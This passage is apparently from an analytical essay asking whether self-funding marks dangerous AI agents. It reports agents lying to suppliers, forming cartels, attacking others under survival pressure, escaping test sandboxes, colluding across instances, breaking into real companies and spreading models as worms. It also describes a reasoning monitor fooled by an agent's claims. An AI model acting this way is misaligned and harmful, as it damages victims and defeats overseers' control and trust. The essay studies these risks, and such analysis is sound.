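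An earlier trial by the same group suggests the same conclusion. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours with $350. Its prompt told it to grow the business as much as possible but didn't mention money. Bottleneck Labs reported that the agent lied and sent spam, while the app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue.

Rules can also affect whether the need to earn leads to misconduct. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a newer trial in which agents choose and run real businesses for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes its first results, from three models that each ran five businesses with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before inference costs. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked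 first with the smallest loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing. Faisal reports only minor misconduct. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date.

These agents also had orders to make a profit, and they did much less harm than the worst of the Bottleneck agents. Their models were also newer, so the difference can't be attributed to the rules alone. But the trial shows that an agent ordered to earn may respond to poor prospects by doing very little, which the drift argument doesn't predict.

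### Agents under threat of shutdown

Perhaps the Bottleneck agents were under the wrong kind of pressure to test the drift argument, which is about agents that must earn to survive. Some projects do tell their agents that they will stop running if they fail.

The iLands agents that emailed Tangermann had human names and asked for sums such as $20. One of them, Yun, wrote that its token budget drained with every action, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me." Its profile picture seemed to show a child, which was manipulative whoever chose it. Yet Yun also reported that it had not pitched to one publication because of a policy against AI writing, which an agent willing to do anything for money would have ignored. The emails show that the threat of running out of money can shape what an agent writes, but they contain nothing worse than begging.

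An agent running Conway Research's automaton software stops existing if it can't pay. *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, by the AI safety group COAI Research, describes the software's survival tiers, including a "critical" one for agents in financial trouble, and its constitution of three laws. The first forbids harm, the second requires the agent to live by honest work, and the third lets it hide its reasoning from strangers. COAI Research argues that an agent close to running out of money is the most likely to interpret these laws in its own favor, especially since it can rewrite most of its own code. The worry is plausible, but COAI Research gives no example of an automaton doing this and thinks current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

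Experiments on survival pressure date back to models that are now obsolete. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where every move used energy and an agent with none left died. The prompt listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but contained no instruction to survive. In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials.

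In a second experiment, the agents had orders to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe, but only 33 per cent of the time when the path crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same drop, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time either way. An agent that refuses to walk into poison disobeys an order but hurts no one, so this result is better evidence about reliability than about danger.

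Newer models still behave very differently from one another. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies, some with agents that all ran on one model and one with a mixture of models. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, while the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents kept order and lost none of their population. If similar environments produce such different results, the model explains much of the behaviour.

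*Survive at All Costs* (2026) comes closer to isolating the threat itself. In its case study, an AI agent managed a company's financial data and annual reports. It did the work properly under normal conditions, but misbehaved when the experimenters told it that it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money. This supports part of the defender's case, since fear of shutdown, or something that works like it, made the agent behave worse. But the agent worked for a company and had no income of its own. Any sponsor can put a subsidized agent under the same pressure by adding a sentence to its prompt.

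### Dishonest selling on Vending-Bench

The most detailed evidence on whether agents cheat for money comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation run by Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and one vending machine and tries to earn as much as it can over a simulated year. In a related contest, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results as of 24 September.

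| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

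Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price.

The lie was profitable in that negotiation, as we would expect from premise 2. Over the whole year, though, the most honest model on the list made the most money. Neither fact settles the question, which depends on how much the same model would make with and without lying. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But at its highest setting it also used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which may have hurt its business more than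 honesty did.

Newer models have not become steadily worse, either. Opus 4.8 dropped most of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, but according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model, Claude Fable 5, resumed it and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, but the later Opus 5.5 considered and rejected them about thirty times.

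Another problem with simulations is that a model may realize it is in one. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending test, recalled details from a paper about it and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It came twelfth in the test. A model that thinks a supplier is imaginary may treat lying as an acceptable move in a game, or it may behave unusually well because it expects to be assessed. In the 2025 grid experiment, adding a sentence that told the model it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 per cent to 17 per cent but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

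None of these vending agents funded itself either. Inference for a simulated year cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs paid for it, since the agents' profits existed only in the simulation. Like the Bottleneck trials, Vending-Bench shows what subsidized agents do when told to make money.

### Separating self-funding from the instruction to earn

An experiment could separate the effect of having to earn from the effect of being told to maximize profit. Half the agents would have to pay for their own inference out of their earnings, and a sponsor would pay for the other half's. Within each half, some agents would be told to make as much money as possible and others to provide a particular service at a fixed price. All the agents would have the same model, tools, starting money and rules. The effect of self-funding would be the difference in harm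 between self-funded and sponsored agents given the same instruction.

The threat of shutdown needs separate treatment because it depends on what the agent believes, not on who pays. *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents, shows one way to do this. It defines eight pressures, each with a high and a low setting. For example, a request to accept shutdown can mean either a short pause or permanent deletion. Earlier findings it cites suggest that the effect of such threats varies a lot. For one model and prompt, removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated scheming, the secret pursuit of a goal the agent isn't supposed to have. In another study, telling models they would never run again only modestly increased their sabotage of shutdown.

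If serious misconduct occurred in 10 per cent of runs with a sponsor and 20 per cent of runs without one, the experiment would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At the Bottleneck trial's average of $400 of inference per run, those 400 runs would cost $160,000. Running 400 simulated years on Vending-Bench with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $42,000, but the experiment would have the weaknesses of a simulation.

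Such an experiment would also have to account for agents that go broke. Self-funding agents that earn nothing would stop after a couple of days and have less time to do harm, so a simple count of incidents would make them look safer than they are. Comparing harm per day of running would be fairer.

The defender has a reasonable point that bankruptcy may affect which agents last, even if self-funding doesn't change how any single agent behaves. Imagine 100 self-funding agents, 90 honest and 10 fraudulent. If a tenth of the honest ones and half of the fraudulent ones cover their costs, 9 honest and 5 fraudulent agents remain, and the share of frauds rises from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. A sponsor who paid for all 100 would keep the share at 10 per cent. This would support the claim that self-funding agents are riskier on average. But the example assumes that fraudulent agents are more likely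 to cover their costs, and fraud may also get an agent's accounts closed. The Qwen agent's $12,350 in invoices brought in nothing before its makers stopped it.

On present evidence, an agent's instructions and model seem to affect how dangerous it is more than who pays for it does. This conclusion is tentative because almost all the agents studied so far had sponsors.

### When the owner swaps in a stronger model

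A harmless bot can also become dangerous without any pressure to earn, because its owner can replace the model it runs on. Vending-Bench gives some idea of how much the model matters, because every model runs the same vending machine with the same task and a $500 starting balance. Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35, and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. In dealing with suppliers, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, while GPT-6 Sol quoted prices it had made up.

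Owners have ordinary reasons to upgrade a bot's model. Anthropic ran a real shop in its San Francisco office with a Claude agent as shopkeeper. The agent lost money, claimed to be human and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic upgraded the model for the project's second phase, hoping it would run the shop better.

Suppose the owner of the 1 per cent trading bot replaces its fixed rule with an AI model that can read the news, send email and revise its own strategy. The bot's wallet and past income stay the same, so a resource test gives the same result just before and just after the change, even though the change makes premise 1 of the drift argument true.

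A test that treats self-funding as the mark of danger can stop flagging an agent just as it becomes more capable, because stronger models often cost more. Suppose an agent earns $300 a year and its only cost is inference. Using the Vending-Bench figures as a rough guide, it would cost $104 a year to run on GPT-6 Sol, so it would fund itself. If its owner moved it to GPT-6 Astra, it would cost $810 a year and the owner would have to cover the $510 shortfall, so the agent would no longer count as self-funding.

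The best case for the self-funding test is an agent that buys its own upgrades. An automaton with a large enough surplus could pay for a stronger model and more computing without an owner approving the purchase or knowing about it. But a sponsor can buy the same upgrade for an agent that earns nothing, and a rich sponsor can buy a much larger one on the first day.

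## Dangerous agents paid for by a person, a company or a state

The necessity claim, that every dangerous agent is self-funding, is false if even one dangerous agent is funded by a sponsor. States, companies and individuals have all paid for agents that might qualify. These sponsors differ in whether they wanted the harm and how soon they knew about it. Both differences matter when a defender of the test replies that the real danger in such cases is the sponsor.

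### Espionage on a state's budget

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of a Chinese-linked spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

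Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. If people supply only 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, the same staff can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included credentials that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

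Anthropic calls the operation "well-resourced" but gives no budget. Each agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial used about $130 of inference a day. At that rate, thirty agents, one per target, would cost about $117,000 a month. The real campaign may have used many more agents, but even ten times that sum is small for an intelligence service. Nothing suggests that the agents earned any income. They produced information that a state wanted for itself, and selling it would usually have defeated the purpose.

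Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign by a group called GTG-20006, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI at every stage of the campaign and targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole email from at least eight organizations and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a government authority in North Africa.

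The harm reached widely, and the people in those records could do nothing to stop it. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude, but that did not recover the records. Anthropic had also found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to some victims' systems on to other teams, so the harm from an agent can continue after the agent has stopped. Both groups' agents were dangerous in the ordinary sense without needing customers, so the necessity claim is false unless its defenders narrow it.

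### NotPetya's ransom and its damage

A program can do widespread harm while earning little money, as NotPetya did before the age of AI agents. In June 2017, it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. It displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, so it looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. A few dozen victims paid about $10,000 in total, but they couldn't get their files back because the program had no working way to restore them.

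The White House put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck later put its own losses at $1.4 billion. NotPetya took in about $10,000, or one dollar for every million dollars of damage. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, which presumably had a motive other than the money.

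| | Income | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The first Spore.fun agent | $114,072 in its wallet after about five months | Speculators' losses on a joke currency |
| NotPetya | About $10,000 in ransom | More than $10 billion |

NotPetya contained no AI model, so it cannot refute a claim about AI agents. It might even count as self-funding, because it ran on its victims' computers and cost its makers roughly nothing to run, so the $10,000 that victims paid more than covered its costs. But the damage would have been the same if nobody had paid, and an inspector who looked at its accounts would have seen only a small, rather unsuccessful extortion scheme.

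### Agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the spies and the makers of NotPetya, OpenAI did not want to do harm. It was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software, and had left off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the agents could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it and went looking for the answers to the test.

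OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had exchanged messages to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

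OpenAI paid for the computing throughout. The agents found a way to get more of it without earning anything. One agent, having concluded that its task was impossible, passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Agents with separate budgets could use them on a common project by sharing notes and dividing up the work.

Money did not drive them either. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it, so they kept going for days. OpenAI found that continuing did not improve their scores. According to the drift argument, an agent tries worse and worse methods because it has bills to pay, but these agents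 did so because they had a task they could not finish.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organizations. A set-up mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions said they were not. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

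Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped. A third, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's database.

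On the way to breaking into a security company, Mythos 5 needed a phone number. It tried several ways of getting the money for one, including looking for cryptocurrency, but all of them failed. It then found a free service that did not require a number. The agent broke into the company even though it could not pay for a phone number, which is a problem for any test that judges danger by earning power.

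Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, reasoning that Claude had thought the targets were simulated. In a fuller assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. All three models had the same sponsor, so the difference must lie in the models.

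It seems fair to call these agents dangerous, though with less confidence than the spies' agents. The harm they did was moderate, and nobody has reported damage close to NotPetya's. But danger also depends on what was likely to happen, and agents with administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked servers) could have done far worse if their task had called for it.

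According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or passed off false results as real. There are many more subsidized agents than self-funding ones, and their developers keep records that outsiders can sometimes inspect, so these incidents don't show that subsidized agents misbehave more often.

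### ChaosGPT and the individual sponsor

ChaosGPT had a worse goal than any of these agents but harmed nobody. In April 2023 an anonymous person set it up using Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 plan and carry out a series of steps. The person gave it five goals, the first of which was to destroy humanity, and posted videos of what it did.

ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. It wrote notes about the bomb and tweeted about it. It also tried to enlist a second AI agent, which refused to help. Twitter then suspended its account.

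Running it cost little. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, so a step that read 7,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 would have cost 27 cents, and a hundred such steps $27. The sponsor could easily have paid for many more steps, but at that level of ability, a thousand more would probably have produced only more web searches and posts.

ChaosGPT was not dangerous, so it is not a counterexample to the necessity claim. A resource test would correctly class it as safe, but only because someone else was paying. The test would still class the agent as safe if that person replaced GPT-4 with a model as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

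Individuals can now do much more with the same amount of money. Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse covers operators ranging from state services to people working alone. One French-speaking criminal, known as frkoo, used ten rented cloud servers to collect other people's passwords and access keys at scale. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic linked to frkoo began with these stolen credentials. Anthropic suspects that frkoo was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. Operators from the same collective stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

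Whether criminals' agents fund themselves depends on what counts as self-funding. Ransoms and sales of stolen cards are income from strangers and may well exceed the cost of the agents, but the money goes to the operator, who decides what to spend on the next attack. One attacker claimed rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims for reporting security flaws while extorting the same companies. A defender of the test could reasonably count some of these cases as evidence for it.

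Spies and criminals now work in much the same way. Anthropic found that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign, in which agents did most of the work while people set targets and reviewed results, had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A resource test would flag a criminal's agents that pay for themselves but pass a spy's agents that do not, even when both steal the same kind of data with the same model.

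### Whether the sponsor is the real danger

A defender of the test can answer that each of these agents had a sponsor who could be held responsible. On this view, the sponsor is the danger and the agent is a tool. Governments can deter a sponsor, victims can sue one, and a regulator can order one to stop. A self-funding agent that has escaped its owner's control leaves nobody to deter or sue, which would make it a different and worse kind of problem.

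Sponsors are part of the danger. ChaosGPT's sponsor supplied its destructive goal, and the spies supplied their agents' targets. But a sponsor's intentions do damage only if the agent can carry them out, and ChaosGPT achieved nothing. A capable agent can also do harm that its sponsor never intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI, which had no wish to harm anyone, was testing them. OpenAI itself wrote of agents that could "take dangerous actions that no human directed."

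The objection also assumes that pressure on the sponsor works, which depends on whether the sponsor wants the harm to end and learns about it in time.

A state that wants the harm is hard to pressure. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Foreign states are also generally immune from lawsuits over such acts. Merck instead sued its own insurers over its NotPetya losses. They had argued that a clause excluding acts of war meant they didn't have to pay. None of this proves that deterrence never works, because nobody can count the attacks a government decided not to make, but the victims of GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 could hardly rely on it.

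Anthropic stopped GTG-1002's use of Claude by banning the accounts as it found them, over about ten days. So someone other than the sponsor can sometimes stop a subsidized agent. Anthropic could also ban a self-funding agent that buys its inference from Anthropic, so this doesn't help a defender tell the two kinds of agent apart. A state can avoid such bans by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. OpenAI expects such models to soon match the abilities of the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

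An individual who intends the harm is easier to arrest than an army officer abroad, if the police can identify them. But ChaosGPT's sponsor stayed anonymous. Lawsuits deter individuals less than they deter companies, because individuals usually have less money and nobody can pay more than they have. A person with $200,000 loses the same $200,000 whether their agent does $1 million of damage or $10 billion, and in the larger case the victims would recover 0.002 cents per dollar of damage.

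Companies fit the objection best. They have money and reputations to lose, and they generally obey the law. OpenAI and Anthropic acted as soon as they understood what was going on, but by then it was too late to prevent the harm. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the security alert that uncovered the agents' activity, and it later locked away the main model's weights and delayed some of its training. Anthropic stopped all its tests of this kind on the day it found the first suspicious records.

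| Incident | First break-in | Sponsor understood | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 10–11 July 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 | About 9 days |
| First three Claude cases | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Up to about 3 months |
| Fourth Claude case | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

In late May, someone at OpenAI noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and accessing the internet, but this information did not reach the people who handled a security incident on 5 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI closed some of the gaps in early July and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents had got round the new restrictions. A sponsor usually has a good reason for running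 an agent, which is also a reason to keep paying when the first signs of trouble are unclear.

*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, September 2026) describes further undisclosed attacks that outside researchers found on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers thought that OpenAI's agents might still have been active in the preceding weeks.

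Victims cannot alert a sponsor to harm they have not noticed. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and stopped it before learning whose agents were responsible. But the first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach about its July findings had noticed nothing. Even the police may be told late. In July 2026 a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The harm was slight, but the delay occurred even though the sponsor had strong reasons to behave well.

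Better monitoring should shorten these delays. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another kind of monitor, which reads an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this too.

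A little arithmetic shows how much the source of an agent's money matters here. Suppose an agent does a steady amount of harm, r, each day. Its sponsor takes d days to find out and then c days to stop it. If the agent would otherwise have kept running, the total harm is

H = r × (d + c).

Self-funding mainly affects c, the time it takes to shut the agents down, so it makes the most difference when people notice the harm quickly but cannot stop it quickly. In OpenAI's case, d, the time it took to notice the harm, was about nine days, and c was close to zero. If the same agents had been paying for their own hosting at a dozen companies, and shutting them down had taken three weeks, d + c would have risen from nine days to 30 and the harm would have more than tripled. If d had been 90 days, the same three weeks would have added only about 23 per cent.

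Anthropic's incidents don't fit the formula, because the agents finished before anyone knew. Each run took between about 10 and 34 hours, so a cut-off would have had to come within a day and a half, but nobody looked for months.

### Restricting the test to loss of control

The remaining defense of the test is to restrict it to loss of control and claim only that every agent beyond control is self-funding. The espionage campaigns are not counterexamples to this narrower claim, because the spies could direct their agents and could have stopped them at any time, which makes those cases misuse. ChaosGPT is not a counterexample either, because its sponsor could have closed the program.

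NotPetya involved both misuse and loss of control. Whoever released it wanted to damage Ukraine, but they could not call it back once it had spread, and it even hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. A sponsor can therefore intend harm and still lose control of it, and by then it makes no difference whether the sponsor keeps paying.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the difficult cases, because whether they count as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's looser definition includes losing the ability to direct a model reliably. OpenAI could shut its agents down throughout, but for at least nine days it was plainly not directing them reliably. Read literally, the EU definition counts that as loss of control. OpenAI was paying for the agents, so on that reading the narrower claim is false.

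A defender can reply that "cannot stop" should not include "did not know that it needed to". That reading is reasonable, but it makes control a rather weak protection, because a car with working brakes would then count as under control even with its driver asleep.

OpenAI's agents fall far short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control of them was neither impossible nor extremely costly. No self-funding agent has met it so far either, since even Spore.fun's agents had a kill switch. The narrower claim, that the first agent to get beyond everyone's control will be one that funds itself, is therefore a prediction with no counterexamples and no supporting cases.

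That prediction is reasonable, since an agent that has left its sponsor must get computing from somewhere and could earn the money for it. But it is a much weaker claim than the one that made self-funding look like the mark of a dangerous agent, and falling back on it has a drawback.

One drawback of restricting the test is that it no longer covers most of the serious harm on record. The theft of 300,000 identity records falls outside it, and so would a version of NotPetya that contained an AI model, if its makers could still stop it. A government that adopted the test would need a separate rule for agents that do what a malicious sponsor wants. A company could also get a very dangerous agent past the test simply by funding the agent.

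The self-funding test would also detect danger late. An agent that eventually escapes its sponsor will probably depend on the sponsor's money at first, as nearly all agents do, and the test would class it as safe throughout that time. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents, looking for answers to a test, gained administrator access to a cluster in the company's own research systems that supported the virtual machines used for such tests. They seem to have had no interest in running without OpenAI. An agent that did want to escape could have used that kind of access to prepare, and the self-funding test would still have classed it as safe because it had no income.

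## Agents that need neither income nor a willing sponsor

An agent can keep running without earning income or having anyone willing to pay for it. It could run for years on money that a stranger gave it once, on computing that a company gives away to anyone who signs up, or on machines whose owners don't know it is there. Such an agent may earn nothing, yet no sponsor could stop it by refusing to pay. Knowing whether it funds itself therefore reveals little about how hard it would be to stop, which is what the resource test was supposed to detect.

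### One large gift

Suppose an agent holds a balance B, spends c a day and earns i a day. As long as c is greater than i, the balance falls by c − i every day, so the agent's runway in days is

T = B / (c − i).

If i is at least c, the balance never falls and the agent funds itself. The table shows how long an agent that costs $1 an hour ($24 a day) can run on each of two starting balances.

| Daily income | Runway on $50,000 | Runway on $50 |
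|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2,083 days (5.7 years) | 2 days |
| $12 | 4,167 days (11.4 years) | 4 days |
| $23 | 50,000 days (137 years) | 50 days |

The agent that starts with $50 and earns $23 a day is only a dollar a day short of covering its costs, but it stops after seven weeks. An agent that earns nothing and starts with $50,000, roughly what Truth Terminal received from one investor, runs about forty times as long. The second agent is the greater concern for anyone worried about agents that keep running without permission.

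If a gift from a stranger counts as income, the test's result can also change from one month to the next. The agent with $50,000 is self-funding in the month the money arrives, when it takes in $50,000 and spends $720. The next month it takes in nothing and fails the test, although it is doing the same things with almost the same balance.

The money could last even longer if computing gets cheaper. At a dollar an hour, the first year costs $8,760. If the price of running the same model halved every year, the second year would cost $4,380 and the third $2,190. The total would never exceed $17,520, so a gift of $50,000 would never run out. Prices are unlikely to fall that steadily, particularly for servers, but waiting for such an agent to run out of money would still be a poor plan.

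The gift could keep one agent running for a long time, but the money would run out much faster if the agent copied itself. If the agent and its copies doubled in number every three days and each cost $24 a day, they would spend the whole $50,000 in about 27 days, by which time there would be about 480 of them.

The giver has much less power than a sponsor, since refusing to send more money would make no difference for 5.7 years. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain's own rules, so an agent that holds its own keys can keep its money even if others object. But hosts and sellers of inference may have more power than the giver, because they can still refuse to take that money.

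### Free computing

An agent can also run for a while without money. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools and lets it work for long periods. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. An agent can therefore copy itself by putting those files on another server and starting OpenClaw there, without moving the model. Several companies offer free hosting that would be good enough for this.

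However, an agent on a free server normally still has to pay for inference, which usually costs more than the server. According to the essay, some agents could use a credit card their owner had given them or a payment account left open in a browser, but most would probably need to raise money eventually.

A model small enough to run on the free server would avoid the inference bill, but it might not be able to do much. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes trying this on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), took up 768 megabytes. It followed the three rules Saxton gave it and correctly turned "about a third" into 33. It then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices and did not exist. This was one informal trial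 of one very small model, and newer small models will do better, but an agent that runs on very little computing power has to give up a good deal of ability.

A company that gives away hosting pays for the agent without having chosen to, so it is at most an accidental sponsor. It can close the account at any time, but it has to notice the agent first, and the agent looks like any other small web application that calls a language model. To grow, an agent would probably need many free accounts, which would make it easier to notice. A self-funding test classes the agent as safe because it has no income, but its safety depends on whether the host is paying attention.

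### Computing power taken without permission

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have run on other people's computers for decades. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported experiments on whether an AI model could spread the same way over cheap household devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

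The researchers first bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, so they split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which means a 1,000-token reply takes 43 minutes. Because the researchers owned the boxes and set up the model themselves, the experiment showed that such devices can run a fairly capable model together, but not that a model could take them over.

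The second experiment, described in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), tested whether a worm could spread through a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. The worm was planted on one machine and had to reach the others and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Smaller models managed many of the separate steps but could not complete the sequence. With only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

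The set-up also made the task easier than it would be outside the laboratory. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) explains that the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself, and whoever ran its server could have ended the outbreak by switching off the server.

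Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux distribution, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread, used their own software to launch them and left the targets unprotected. Kurtzer is right that the study did not demonstrate a rogue AI, and Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." But the study also measured whether a model can get itself working on unfamiliar equipment, and the lack of a login on the targets doesn't affect that result. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. When small models left notes for their successors, their success rate at this kind of task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

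Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The model directing the spread might then fit on the devices it had taken over, so there would be no separate server to switch off.

The hijacked boxes would provide little computing power. 华尔街见闻 mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them television boxes of this kind. In groups of 15, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would only match about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. If those chips rent for $3 an hour each, a company could get the same computing power for $2,880 a day. The advantage of hijacked boxes is that two million separate owners would have to unplug them, and each has little reason to notice anything. A box that draws 5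 watts, at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, adds about 73 cents to its owner's monthly electricity bill, and most owners would have left it on anyway.

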